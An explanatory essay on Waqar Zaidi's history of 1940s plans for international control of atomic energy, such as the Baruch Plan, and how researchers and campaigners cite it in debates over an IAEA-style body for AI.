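# Waqar Zaidi's history of atomic control in the debate over an "IAEA for AI"

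## What did Zaidi write about the international control of atomic energy?

International control was the 1940s term for regulating atomic weapons, and the science, materials and plants behind them, through binding agreements or an international body. Scientists and officials in Britain and the United States drew up several plans for it, and in June 1946 the American government presented one of them, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations. The Soviet Union would not accept it, and the nuclear arms race went ahead. People are discussing the episode again because some proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) are modeled on nuclear institutions, and people debating them have turned to the historian Waqar Zaidi for background.

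Zaidi is an associate professor of history at the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) in Pakistan, with a first degree in physics from Oxford and a doctorate in the history of science from Imperial College London. LUMS's profile *Dr. Waqar Zaidi* also lists a research affiliation with the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. The first of his two relevant works is a 2021 report, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, written with Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who was then at the same centre. The second is his own book, *Technological Internationalism and World Order*, which Cambridge University Press published in 2021 and in paperback in 2023.

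### The plans of 1944 to 1946

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr was arguing for international control a year before the first atomic bomb test. He met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the project and open talks before an arms race began. His memorandum for Roosevelt gave no specifics on inspection, stages or raw materials. Bohr thought his meeting with Roosevelt had gone well, but Zaidi and Dafoe write that it mainly made the president wonder whether Bohr was a security risk. Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

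In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime science, proposed sharing basic science first, then setting up UN inspection, and converting the American bombs to peaceful uses only at the end. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, took a modified version to Moscow in December. Stalin agreed to a UN Atomic Energy Commission, and the General Assembly created it in January 1946. Meanwhile, Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, to work out what the United States should propose to the commission. The committee's consultants, led by David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority, relied heavily on J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory. Their plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, came out in March 1946.

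The consultants judged that inspection alone would not be enough, so a new UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own the world's fissionable raw materials and carry out every activity with a military application itself, from mining and refining to research on weapons. States could keep power stations and civilian research, using "denatured" fuel that supposedly could not go into a bomb. The Authority would spread its plants over many countries so that no single state would hold most of them if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its materials and plants in stages and its bombs last of all, and the consultants set no date by which it had to stop making bombs. Other scientists attacked the idea of denaturing soon after publication, and it never worked.

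President Truman then appointed Bernard Baruch, a financier, to represent the United States on the new Commission, with power to shape the proposal. Baruch kept the Authority and the idea of stages but made four changes to the plan.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report, March 1946 | Baruch Plan, June 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining | The Authority owns and runs all of it | Private industry does it; the Authority manages only activities "potentially dangerous to world security" and inspects or licenses the rest |
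| Violations | No set punishment | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack |
| Security Council veto | Not dealt with | No veto on atomic matters |
| First step | Both sides give up information gradually | A survey of Soviet resources, with no American disclosure in return at that point |

The change to the first step probably mattered most. Zaidi and Dafoe call it a "hidden U.S. veto" because the Americans would learn what the Soviets had, give up little, and still be free to walk away. Baruch fought hardest over the Security Council veto. Acheson and others pointed out that this was close to pointless, since a state that broke the treaty would face the threat of war whatever the voting rules were. Baruch wanted changes partly because he did not want to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. Zaidi and Dafoe give two other likely reasons for the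 changes, which were to protect the United States if the scheme broke down and to leave room for private business.

Andrei Gromyko gave the Soviet answer on 19 June, five days after Baruch's speech. He proposed banning atomic weapons, destroying existing ones within three months of a treaty, leaving punishment to each country's own laws, and keeping the veto. Only the United States had any bombs to destroy. Historians think the Soviets did not expect the United States to agree and made the offer largely for propaganda.

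The vote came at the end of December 1946, with ten in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Zaidi and Dafoe place it in the Security Council, but that had only eleven members at the time. The vote must have been in the Atomic Energy Commission, which had twelve because Canada sat on it as well. The Commission was voting to send its report to the Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, describes the same sequence and says the Council settled nothing and sent the question back in March 1947. (Wu dates the Commission's first report to December 1947, evidently a slip for 1946.) The talks continued until November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested a bomb.

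The two bodies now named in AI proposals were founded later and have different roles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear energy and inspects states' civil nuclear activity. It does not own the world's uranium or run its reactors, which the Atomic Development Authority would have done. CERN, founded in 1954, is a European particle physics laboratory near Geneva where member states pool money and scientists. It has no role in controlling weapons.

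### The 2021 report and its lessons

Zaidi and Dafoe wrote for people thinking about how to govern powerful new technologies, especially AI. They organised the report by lesson so that readers in a hurry can skip the history. The report covers roughly 1943 to 1951, focusing on 1945 and 1946. They say the comparison with AI is imperfect and list the differences.

They draw mostly on other historians, with some primary documents. They rely heavily on Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon*, a history of American atomic policy from 1945 to 1950, which they call their "most detailed and reliable source". They used the second edition, from 1988, when the Soviet archives were still closed. For Stalin's side they use later work by David Holloway, Vladislav Zubok and others, but they concede that there is not much of it and that the report is mostly about the United States. They also concede that this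 is a single case and that a large shock could have changed the outcome, so they ask readers to learn from how people behaved along the way and put less weight on the plan's failure.

The introduction has nine lessons.

1. Proposals that would normally look naive or extreme can win serious discussion and even become official policy. It helps if the technology is spectacularly disruptive and if people already feel that ordinary politics has failed, as many did after the war.
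2. People support or oppose international control for different reasons, and they change their minds. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, at one point wanted the Soviet Union to liberalise before it got any atomic cooperation. By September 1945, on the point of retiring, Stimson was proposing a simple covenant among the great powers. Zaidi and Dafoe take a practical tip from this: look for officials who are about to leave office.
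3. Realists, by which they mean people who think first of national power, can support control, and it may never become policy without them.
4. Secrecy and security will play a central part in the discussion.
5. Public opinion will have a strong effect, coherent or not. In September 1945 about 70 per cent of Americans surveyed did not want to share the secret of the bomb, and 90 per cent thought the country could not keep it for long anyway.
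6. Technical experts can shape policy, though opponents will call them naive. Oppenheimer had to teach the rest of the group about atomic energy before there could be an Acheson-Lilienthal Report at all. George Kennan of the State Department, after meeting some of the campaigning scientists, judged them politically "as innocent as six-year-old maidens".
7. Governments muddle through. Byrnes set up Acheson's committee partly to keep atomic diplomacy inside the State Department and away from Congress.
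8. Agreement on a workable scheme is hard to reach, even with goodwill, because some of the obstacles are strategic.
9. Attempts at cooperation carry risks of their own. American officials worried about helping the Soviet bomb project along, and Soviet officials had reason to worry that inspectors would find targets for a preventive attack.

The historical cases are more informative than the headings, some of which would apply to almost any large question of foreign policy. Zaidi and Dafoe more or less admit this when they say that policymaking has long been recognised as messy.

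A tenth lesson, that even a preventive strike may gain support, appears only in the body of the report, so someone who reads just the introduction and table of contents will get a milder picture of what people proposed in the 1940s. During the American monopoly, generals such as Curtis LeMay favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union getting the bomb, and one listener recalled Bertrand Russell arguing for a nuclear attack while there was still time. Zaidi and Dafoe write that no strike happened because the public was sick of war, the army had demobilised, planners did not know where the Soviet plants were, and the United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 a year later. They also write that Truman briefly considered a strike in 1953 after the first Soviet hydrogen bomb test. This must be a mistake, because Truman left office that January and the test came in August.

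### Secrecy and General Groves

The evidence for the fourth lesson is mostly about Leslie Groves, the army engineer who directed the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. Groves was first responsible for building factories, then took on scientific research, weapon design, security and intelligence, and finally gained a voice in high policy. At each step he decided who could know what. He could win an argument by pointing out that the other person had not seen the secret information, and he cast doubt on the discretion or loyalty of people who disagreed with him, including Bohr, Oppenheimer and Lilienthal.

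The worst damage was to the government's forecast of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. Groves usually said twenty years. Bush, the chemist James Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard all thought it would be much sooner, but security rules kept them from making the case properly. Groves's confidence came in large part from an effort to buy up the world's uranium; in December 1945 he claimed control of 97 per cent of output. The effort was a state secret, so outsiders could not check his reasoning. Zaidi and Dafoe trace Truman's belief in a long monopoly directly to Groves. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The error mattered for international control because an official who expects a twenty-year lead has much less reason to bargain it away than one who expects four.

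Secrecy also kept the American military from knowing its own strength. In January 1946 a committee of war planners chose 17 Soviet cities as targets and calculated that attacking them would take 98 atomic bombs, with another 98 in reserve. At the end of that year the United States had about seven. Zaidi and Dafoe's two accounts of this plan are not quite consistent. In one, the planners calculate that they would need 196 bombs, and in the other they assume that they already have them. The second would be a far worse mistake, since planners may reasonably ask for weapons that do not exist yet. Either way, there is plenty of other evidence of ignorance. None of the bases for the attack had the pits needed to load an atomic bomb, the Joint Chiefs of Staff complained that Groves was withholding intelligence, and Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 to learn how small the stockpile was.

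In February 1946 the press reported a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and public and government support for international control fell. Even scientists drew back, amid rumours that a congressional committee was about to investigate them. Groves may have leaked the story, though Zaidi and Dafoe note that the FBI could equally have done so.

The report includes cases that don't fit the simple claim that secrecy helps hawks. Groves backed an official account of how the Manhattan Project had worked, which was published days after Hiroshima, and the Soviet secret police had 30,000 copies printed in translation. Szilard and Lilienthal, who wanted less secrecy, complained that the account gave too much away because they could use the complaint against the military. Zaidi and Dafoe also acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy sometimes helps diplomacy, as when Richard Nixon approached China.

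### Baruch and Truman as supporters

Realists had several reasons to back a plan they had little faith in. The plan was popular, and if talks failed, they could blame Moscow. Some may also have thought that Baruch's version conceded as much as the United States safely could, so they had nothing to lose by offering it and no reason to go further.

Baruch fits this description well. He and his team preferred no deal to a softer one because they expected that, without a deal, the United States would dominate atomic weapons for decades. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians largely attribute his lack of effort in the negotiations to this. He quickly gave up on control once the talks stalled, and they describe him as "only weakly committed to it, if at all". For much of this they rely on one historian, Shane Maddock, who has also suggested that Baruch designed the plan as propaganda from the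 start, a reading they mention but don't adopt.

The evidence on Truman is thinner. Public pressure pushed him into endorsing the principle of international control in late 1945, before Byrnes had obtained anything from Moscow in return. He was interested enough to let a proposal go forward, but by mid-1946 he had lost interest, having concluded that concessions would not restrain Soviet foreign policy. He may have been cynical, or he may just as well have changed his mind as relations got worse. Zaidi and Dafoe call the depth of his commitment "unclear". His choice of Baruch is more telling. Truman picked him largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him, and soon regretted it. The appointment gave Truman political cover at home but led to a plan with terms even less attractive to Moscow. The introduction's wording of the third lesson omits this problem, that the realists whose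 support makes a proposal official may also rewrite it.

### The book: from bombers to atomic bombs

*Technological Internationalism and World Order* grew out of Zaidi's doctoral thesis, draws on archives in Britain and the United States, and won the 2022 Turriano Prize for the best book in the history of technology. Four of its seven chapters deal mainly with aviation and two with atomic energy.

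Zaidi opens with a lecture Lilienthal gave at Princeton in 1963, a few months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which Lilienthal took back much of what he had believed in 1946. Lilienthal said the bomb had seemed so enormous that he and his colleagues felt bound to look for a "Grand Solution" on the same scale. Zaidi examines where that conviction came from and concludes that much of it predated the bomb.

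Zaidi argues that proposals for international control of atomic energy built on earlier proposals for aviation, and sets out to correct historians, who had generally treated atomic internationalism as the work of scientists reacting to the bomb itself. "The aeroplane and bombing", Zaidi writes, "laid the foundation for internationalist responses to the atomic bomb". In the 1920s and 1930s, the bomber was the frightening new machine. *Technological Internationalism* (2021), a short piece on the publisher's blog, describes proposals from around the time of the 1932 Geneva disarmament conference under which states would surrender their bombers and large airliners to the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, and keep only light aircraft. The League would run an airline, and an air force to enforce international law. British and American campaigners revived the idea during the Second World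 War, and a version went into Article 45 of the UN Charter, although no UN air force ever formed. After Hiroshima, the same kind of people turned to atomic energy.

Zaidi uses the term "technological internationalism" for the belief behind the plans for both aviation and atomic energy, that modern machines make a new world order necessary and, in the hands of experts, possible. Its supporters wanted an international body to own or regulate each technology and to use it, rather than ban it. The expert authority was to be an Aerial Board of Control for aviation and the Atomic Development Authority for atomic energy. Many of these supporters were also willing to bomb people. Zaidi stresses that the international air police were a military force, armed in some post-1945 schemes with atomic bombs, and that their backers could call an air raid law enforcement because an international authority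 would have ordered it. Against that background, Baruch's "swift, and sure punishment" looks more like a familiar idea from the previous two decades than one financier's personal addition.

The two works differ slightly here. In the report, Zaidi and Dafoe treat the 1940s as a rare moment when a shocking invention and a recent war opened the way to radical plans, and they describe aviation in a footnote as the "next best analogy". In the book, campaigners had been promoting much the same plan for over twenty years and then adapted it to the bomb. Both can be true. The shock of 1945 would explain why governments listened, and the older campaign would explain why a plan was ready and why it reflected the belief that a powerful technology needed a single international owner.

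## Who has used Zaidi's work in the debate over AI institutions, and for what?

In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI and the Secretary-General of the United Nations each suggested an AI body like the IAEA. That made the failed plans for atomic control in the 1940s more interesting, because they too would have put a dangerous new technology under an international authority. AI governance researchers have cited Zaidi's work to widen the range of options people consider, warn about what can go wrong, and explain how AI differs from atomic energy.

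### The proposals of 2023 and where they stand

In May 2023, according to Quartz, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress for a new American agency to license large AI models. He and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever went further the following week. In a blog post of 22 May, *Governance of superintelligence*, they wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for AI more capable than people. The body would have authority over any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run AI). It could inspect systems, demand audits, test whether systems met safety standards, and restrict how widely companies deployed them. Companies could start by adopting some of the rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then put them into law. The three founders did not want to stop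 the technology. They thought stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail.

According to the acknowledgments, Jade Leung helped with both the proposal and Zaidi and Dafoe's report. This is only weak evidence that the report influenced the proposal.

The idea of an international AI agency also predates the blog post. Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, argued for one in August 2021, and Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel did so in *The Economist* in April 2023. Chesterman (2025) lists both articles in a footnote in *Silicon Sovereigns*.

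António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, spoke in favour of an AI agency on 12 June 2023, at a press briefing he had called to discuss false information on digital platforms. In his opening remarks, which the UN published as *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, he mentioned that AI developers themselves were comparing the danger to nuclear war. Xinhua's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023) quotes him as favourable to an agency "inspired by what the International Agency of Atomic Energy is today". The New Arab's *UN chief Guterres backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* describes this as support for a proposal by AI executives, but Guterres was much less specific about the agency's powers than Altman and his colleagues had been. He committed more firmly to setting up an advisory body.

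People who call for a CERN for AI want countries to do research together, which is different from inspecting one another's projects. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, counts CERN among the nuclear models that people have adapted for AI, along with the IAEA and the Manhattan Project. CERN is an odd member of that group because it is a physics laboratory.

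As of late 2026, an IAEA for AI is still only a proposal. The advisory body Guterres wanted was created and issued its final report in September 2024. It found that the G7 countries belonged to all of the leading international efforts to govern AI that it examined, while more than a hundred states belonged to none. The Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted the same month, asks the Secretary-General to propose an office that would use existing resources to coordinate the UN's own work on AI, but it does not mention an agency.

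Chesterman concludes that there is "no appetite for anything remotely as elaborate as" the IAEA. He wrote this in May 2025 and left it unchanged in the journal version of January 2026. He was well placed to judge because, as he discloses, he was the advisory body's Principal Researcher while it drafted the report. He had also argued for an agency himself, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the lack of interest.

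Some politicians still use the nuclear comparison. In Statement's *British Foreign Secretary Warns of Hiroshima Moment for AI*, Yvette Cooper invokes the bombing of Hiroshima to argue for international rules before a catastrophe happens. A government could support such rules without wanting foreign inspectors in its data centres.

### Early readers and campaigners

Trager cited Zaidi's book before the 2023 proposals, in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022). He argues that the atomic bomb began a new era, in which governments tried to control the spread of dangerous technologies in peacetime as well as their use in war. In a footnote, he cites Zaidi on an earlier case, the interwar proposals to internationalise air power. The citation is accurate, but it undermines his claim of a new era, because Zaidi wrote the book partly to show that the atomic plans continued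 the aviation plans.

Trager uses the Baruch Plan as a warning about lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator. A ban would need intrusive monitoring, which he expects some states to refuse, as the Soviet Union did in 1946. He prefers to let a few powerful states keep the weapons, give those states a reason to stop others from getting them, and offer security guarantees to countries that go without. The planners of 1946, by contrast, wanted to take dangerous atomic work away from all states.

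In April 2023, a month before OpenAI's post, the economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the report's abstract on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in a post titled *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons*. He called the report "exactly the kind of work people should be doing" but drew no lesson from it, so the post shows only that the report had a well-known admirer before the IAEA comparison became popular.

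The Centre for the Governance of AI says on its page for Zaidi and Dafoe's report that a *Financial Times* op-ed discussed the report, but gives no author, title or date. The op-ed may be *The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now*, which covers the same history. That piece calls the American offer of 1946 "unprecedented and noble" and urges governments to be as wise about AI by controlling its most harmful military uses and sharing the benefits. It concedes that China and Russia would probably refuse at first. Its view of the American offer is much kinder than Zaidi and Dafoe's.

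BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, has brought the report to more readers through AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, which reprints extracts from it and from two books on arms control. The extracts from the report cover the reasons for comparing AI with nuclear technology, the seven technical differences between them, and the first lesson, that radical proposals can get a serious hearing. They also cover the conditions that helped the Acheson-Lilienthal Report: the shock of the bomb and the recent war, the postwar rebuilding and growing American influence that had made new international bodies possible, and an organised campaign by the atomic scientists.

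The BlueDot team cut the sentence in which Zaidi and Dafoe call the nuclear case "a poor analogy" in a number of ways, and the warning that it is a single case. They kept two of the four differences in historical setting but left out that the great powers of the 1940s had more sharply opposed interests than today's and knew less about each other. Both omitted differences suggest that agreement might be easier now, or at least that it looked easier in 2021. Students therefore see most of the reasons AI is harder to control but miss the main reasons to think cooperation has become easier.

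The campaigners who have adopted the Baruch Plan's name rely on the plan itself. Rufo Guerreschi, an Italian activist, launched the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI in July 2024. In its application on the funding site Manifund, the Coalition proposes an intergovernmental organisation with a safety agency to set and enforce standards, a public-benefit laboratory to develop safe AI, and an agency for secure computing. This organisation would combine an IAEA for AI with a CERN for AI, and would have more power than either the IAEA or CERN.

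In an appeal for funds written around the start of 2026, Guerreschi describes a strategy of winning over people close to Donald Trump so that he and Xi Jinping will lead a treaty together. Guerreschi points out that Baruch presented his plan for atomic control on the day Trump was born. The small operation had received $60,000 from its main funder and was spending $7,500 a month.

The appeal does not mention Zaidi or Dafoe. For authority, it names well-known people in AI who have spoken of the Baruch Plan as a model, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and says clearly that they are not members of the Coalition. Guerreschi expects to succeed with "a more effective treaty-making model", but a better way of drafting treaties would have dealt with very little of what caused the failure of 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure was "overdetermined".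 American and Soviet expectations were far apart, the two countries' interests clashed around the world, mistrust had been growing since early 1945, and by mid-1946 the American government had lost whatever hope it had.

The Trustless Computing Association's *Announcement of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan of AI* also describes the plan as control over the whole nuclear supply chain. That description fits the Acheson-Lilienthal Report better than Baruch's version, which left mining and refining to private companies.

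Other writers have also drawn lessons from the plan. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, discusses it alongside the later Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, where each side could check on the other by its own technical means and depended less on inspectors. The first takeaway in Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) is that international agreements are hard, "especially with dictatorships", though Galilei is unsure which lessons matter most. Zaidi and Dafoe would attribute a good part of the difficulty to Washington.

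### Hatz's review of 43 works

Hatz's review gives a better idea of how researchers use the report. It covers 43 works that are mainly about AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on nuclear history, strategy or institutions. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language work that combined "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control", "IAEA" and "CERN", and found more by following up references. Hatz excluded works that compared AI with nuclear technology without examining a nuclear case or theory, works that made no recommendations, and arguments for extending existing law to cover particular uses of AI.

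These rules suit a review of lessons, but they favour people who think there are lessons to learn. Someone who dismisses the comparison in a few pages would probably not qualify, so the 43 works are a poor guide to how many experts accept the nuclear analogy. Hatz, who defends the analogy's value, cites several critics from outside the sample.

Hatz sorts the works into four groups: the early development of a technology, international security, international institutions, and safety regulation within countries. The report by Zaidi and Dafoe is in the first group. In the section on institutions, ten works discuss the IAEA as a model, but Hatz mentions Zaidi and Dafoe only once, on the role of private companies. Hatz also finds that newer studies tend to look at later nuclear history, such as the IAEA and arms control treaties, while earlier ones more often looked at the 1940s. Judging by this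 sample, the report has played little part in the case for an IAEA for AI.

The table lists what Hatz takes from Zaidi and Dafoe and compares it with the original.

| What Hatz takes from the report | Purpose | Comparison with the original |
|---|---|---|
| AI and nuclear technology can both do great good and great harm, and nuclear history is a relevant guide to very large risks | Reason to compare | Accurate |
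| Great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race, and influential people considered giving up a monopoly | Wider options | Accurate, and close to the original wording |
| The shock of the bomb and a sense of crisis won a hearing for proposals that would normally look naive | Wider options | Accurate, but the page cited is where the lesson on secrecy begins, eight pages after the start of the right one |
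| Bohr's appeals, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan each proposed an international body to control raw materials and monopolise dangerous work | Wider options | True of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, only partly true of the Baruch Plan, and wrong for Bohr, whose memorandum gave no such details |
| The radical proposals of the 1940s make bold ideas for AI easier to discuss | Wider options | Stretched |
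| Secrecy can damage deliberation and trust | Warning | Accurate, without the footnote on cases where secrecy helps diplomacy |
| Support for control wore away through Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, secrecy and domestic politics | Warning | Mostly accurate, but some of the support was cynical from the start |
| Private companies and other non-state actors have a large role in AI | Difference from AI | Accurate, but Hatz uses it as an objection to an IAEA for AI |
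| The history is a single case, and the record may be biased | Caution about method | Accurate |

The "stretched" claim matters because it is the most useful one for people with bold proposals. Zaidi and Dafoe hoped to expand the range of "political dynamics and opportunities" that readers would consider. Those dynamics include cynical support, muddle and even preventive war, so the report could make a reader more wary of radical schemes. Hatz cites the same page to support the idea that the history legitimises discussion of proposals such as an international monopoly over key resources. That idea is Hatz's inference, though the history may well have that effect.

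Hatz makes a more serious mistake about dates by grouping the report with studies of the years from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first bomb test in 1945. Katja Grace's study of Leo Szilard and Toby Ord's study of the Manhattan Project belong in that group, but Zaidi and Dafoe deal mainly with 1945 and 1946. Two paragraphs later, Hatz correctly gives their period as 1944 to 1951. The mistake affects the argument because Hatz compares the years before the bomb with the present, when researchers expect much more powerful AI but do not yet have it. Most of the politicians in Zaidi and Dafoe's report already knew what had happened to Hiroshima, so their willingness to consider radical plans is weak evidence about what governments will do before a disaster. Zaidi and Dafoe themselves list AI's lack of such a visible example as a difference between it and the bomb.

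### Chesterman on the book

In his essay, Chesterman reviews Zaidi's book alongside two others. Verity Harding's *AI Needs You* draws lessons from the space race, in vitro fertilisation and the early internet, and Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson's *Power and Progress* examines who has gained from new technology over the past thousand years. Chesterman's own main concern is that power over AI has moved from governments to companies.

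Chesterman summarises Zaidi fairly, noting that the aviation and atomic schemes failed but left traces in the more modest international oversight that followed. He also cites Zaidi's point that many plans for a world air force really meant one country's own air force under an international flag. He adds that Article 43 of the UN Charter required states to negotiate agreements to provide forces to the Security Council "as soon as possible", but they have never concluded one.

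Chesterman then applies the book to the present. In his view, technological internationalism survives in proposals to have global experts govern AI, and he names academics, technology executives and Guterres as people who have embraced the nuclear comparison. He includes himself among the academics, citing his 2021 article. This extension of Zaidi's argument is Chesterman's, and it is plausible because Altman and his colleagues also wanted an international authority with technical powers over a technology they meant to keep developing.

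Chesterman mostly uses the history as a warning. He points to a lack of political will, and he also thinks the UN is badly suited to dealing with companies. The General Assembly's first resolution on AI, in March 2024, called on states "and, where applicable, other stakeholders" to avoid systems that endanger human rights, but only encouraged the private sector to obey the law. The aviation and atomic planners had a simpler problem in this respect, at least for the bomb, because it belonged to a government.

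The journal version is less convincing when it draws parallels between the internationalism in Zaidi's book and alternatives to advertising-funded technology companies, such as Wikipedia, which a non-profit foundation supports. Wikipedia has little in common with the world authority, equipped with its own bombers, that the campaigners Zaidi describes wanted.

Chesterman notes that none of the three books explicitly makes international law or institutions the main answer to AI. Zaidi mentions AI in only one sentence of his, on the last page, where he writes that it offers economic growth, arms races "and possibly the extinction of the human race". He and Dafoe discuss AI at more length in their report, but they wrote it two years before the proposals of 2023. None of the researchers who cite the two works quotes Zaidi on whether AI needs an IAEA or a CERN, and no statement by him on the question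 has turned up.

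## Is early nuclear technology a fair comparison for AI?

Zaidi and Dafoe think the comparison is good enough for studying how governments behave when a dangerous technology appears, but too weak for predicting whether AI will come under international control. They mention aviation, chemical and biological weapons, telecommunications and the internet as other technologies that people have tried to govern internationally, and give five reasons for choosing the bomb. Governments took it seriously from the moment they revealed it. It was so sudden and strange that people were unsure what it would do, and they argued widely in public about it, including about its ethics. Many people, some of them in power, saw it as a threat to human existence and so debated international control. States were negotiating while competing in an arms race. Finally, the science was complicated and moving fast.

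Only the last reason is about the technology itself. The other four are about how people reacted, so they show that the 1940s left a rich record but provide little evidence on whether a bomb resembles a language model. When Zaidi and Dafoe compare the technologies, they list seven differences.

| | Nuclear technology | AI, as it looked in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | States controlled and funded it in the early decades | Mainly private companies, likely to carry on whatever governments do |
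| Secrecy | Closely guarded, though the basic science was widely known | International, widely held and public |
| Economic spread | Uncertain economic value, and only a few sites | Already in use worldwide, with lower barriers to entry |
| Visibility of the risks | Fairly easy to understand | Accident risks are subtle, depend on theory or sound fantastic |
| Difficulty of safety | Bombs and power plants do not adapt | Complex adaptive systems, so accidents are probably harder to manage |
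| Verification | Outsiders can observe tests and missile deployments, and controls on supply disrupt little industry | Harder on both counts |
| Strategic value | Levels off once a state can reliably strike back after a nuclear attack | No obvious levelling off |

The table's last two rows partly compare AI with the wrong decade. In 1946 nobody had intercontinental missiles or a secure force for striking back. Verification also looked hard then, which is why the Acheson-Lilienthal plan did not rely on inspection alone. On these points AI resembles the atomic energy of 1946 more than the table suggests.

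Zaidi and Dafoe add four differences in historical setting. The atomic talks followed a catastrophic war, and the world had seen what the bomb did to two cities. The negotiating powers had just been allies, but their political and economic systems were incompatible, so each tended to see the other's gain as its own loss. They also had less culture and ideology in common than today's great powers, and knew less about each other.

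Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case, which one large shock could have changed. (This fits a little awkwardly with their judgement that the failure was "overdetermined", though a big enough shock could perhaps have outweighed several causes.) The decisions along the way are better evidence than the outcome, because there were many of them and the lessons of most don't depend on how the talks ended. For example, Groves's security rules would have kept better-informed people from correcting his forecast that a Soviet bomb was twenty years away, even if Stalin had signed a treaty. Still, a small circle of Americans made most of the decisions that the report covers, so the habits of that circle can easily be mistaken for a general rule.

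### The later critics

Most of the objections critics have raised since 2023 were already on the 2021 list. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, set out ten features that they say only AI has. At least six of these were on the 2021 list: its many uses, private leadership, decentralisation, open availability, advantages that do not plateau, and the absence so far of mass deaths. They add that in 2023 companies built 51 notable machine learning models and governments built two. The Observer Research Foundation's *The Manhattan Project for AI is a bad idea* compares the Manhattan Project's budget of about $30 billion in today's money with Google's AI research budget of about $200 billion over a decade.

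In a 2023 Vox article, *Panic about overhyped AI risk*, Kaushik and Korda object that nuclear weapons belong to states and are useful only for destruction or the threat of it, while private citizens can use AI for many purposes. This objection works against a comparison with weapons, but less well against Zaidi and Dafoe, who compare AI with nuclear technology as a whole. The planners of the 1940s also expected large benefits from atomic energy, which is why they did not simply propose to ban it.

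Stewart (2023), in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article titled *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, argues that nobody has yet established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world, and that states will not act together until they agree that a threat is real and what it is. The second claim takes the point about visibility further, because it makes public understanding a condition for any agreement.

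The history only partly supports this. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA at the University of Vienna, calls it "too simple" to say that the shock of Hiroshima persuaded world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several people prominent in the early nuclear age believed they could not stop the spread, and the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to set up. The negotiators in 1946 all knew what the bomb could do and still failed to agree, so consensus on the danger, though it may be necessary, clearly wasn't sufficient.

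Klyman and Piliero also object that AI has no dividing line between civil and military use, a point missing from the 2021 list. A country can run a power reactor without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel, two processes that they say have no peaceful purpose. An AI system that helps chemists find drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. They overstate the nuclear side of this contrast, since France has long extracted plutonium from spent fuel to make more reactor fuel. Röhrlich replies that most nuclear proliferation crises were disputes about where the line lay, and that diplomats, lawyers and engineers had to negotiate it. In 1946 there was hardly a line at all, and Oppenheimer's group hoped to create one with "denatured" fuel but failed. Part of the objection still holds, because negotiators dealing with plutonium at least had a substance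 to measure.

Dumbacher (2025), a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, would use different precedents. Dumbacher's *The Path of Most Resistance* separates technologies that act by physical force from those that act through information. The physical group includes aircraft, chemical weapons and nuclear fission, and several of its technologies came under binding treaties and inspections. States did much less about the information group. They created a union to coordinate radio frequencies, made non-binding recommendations on cyberattacks, and agreed on nothing for automation. Dumbacher expects similarly weak governance of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas. Three information technologies are a small sample, and the physical group includes biological weapons, whose treaty has little enforcement. But if Dumbacher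 is right, even the failed atomic talks are too hopeful a precedent for AI.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) warns that the nuclear comparison raises expectations too high and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. That could be true even if the comparison were accurate.

Hatz defends the analogy by arguing that several of its uses don't require the technologies to be much alike. People draw concepts from it, such as "mutual assured AI malfunction", which was inspired by mutual assured destruction. This is the idea that rivals might hold back from seeking AI dominance if each could sabotage the other's AI infrastructure. People also draw warnings from the analogy, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, and use it to widen the range of options they can discuss. On this view, it is also useful to find that a successful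 nuclear policy would fail for AI.

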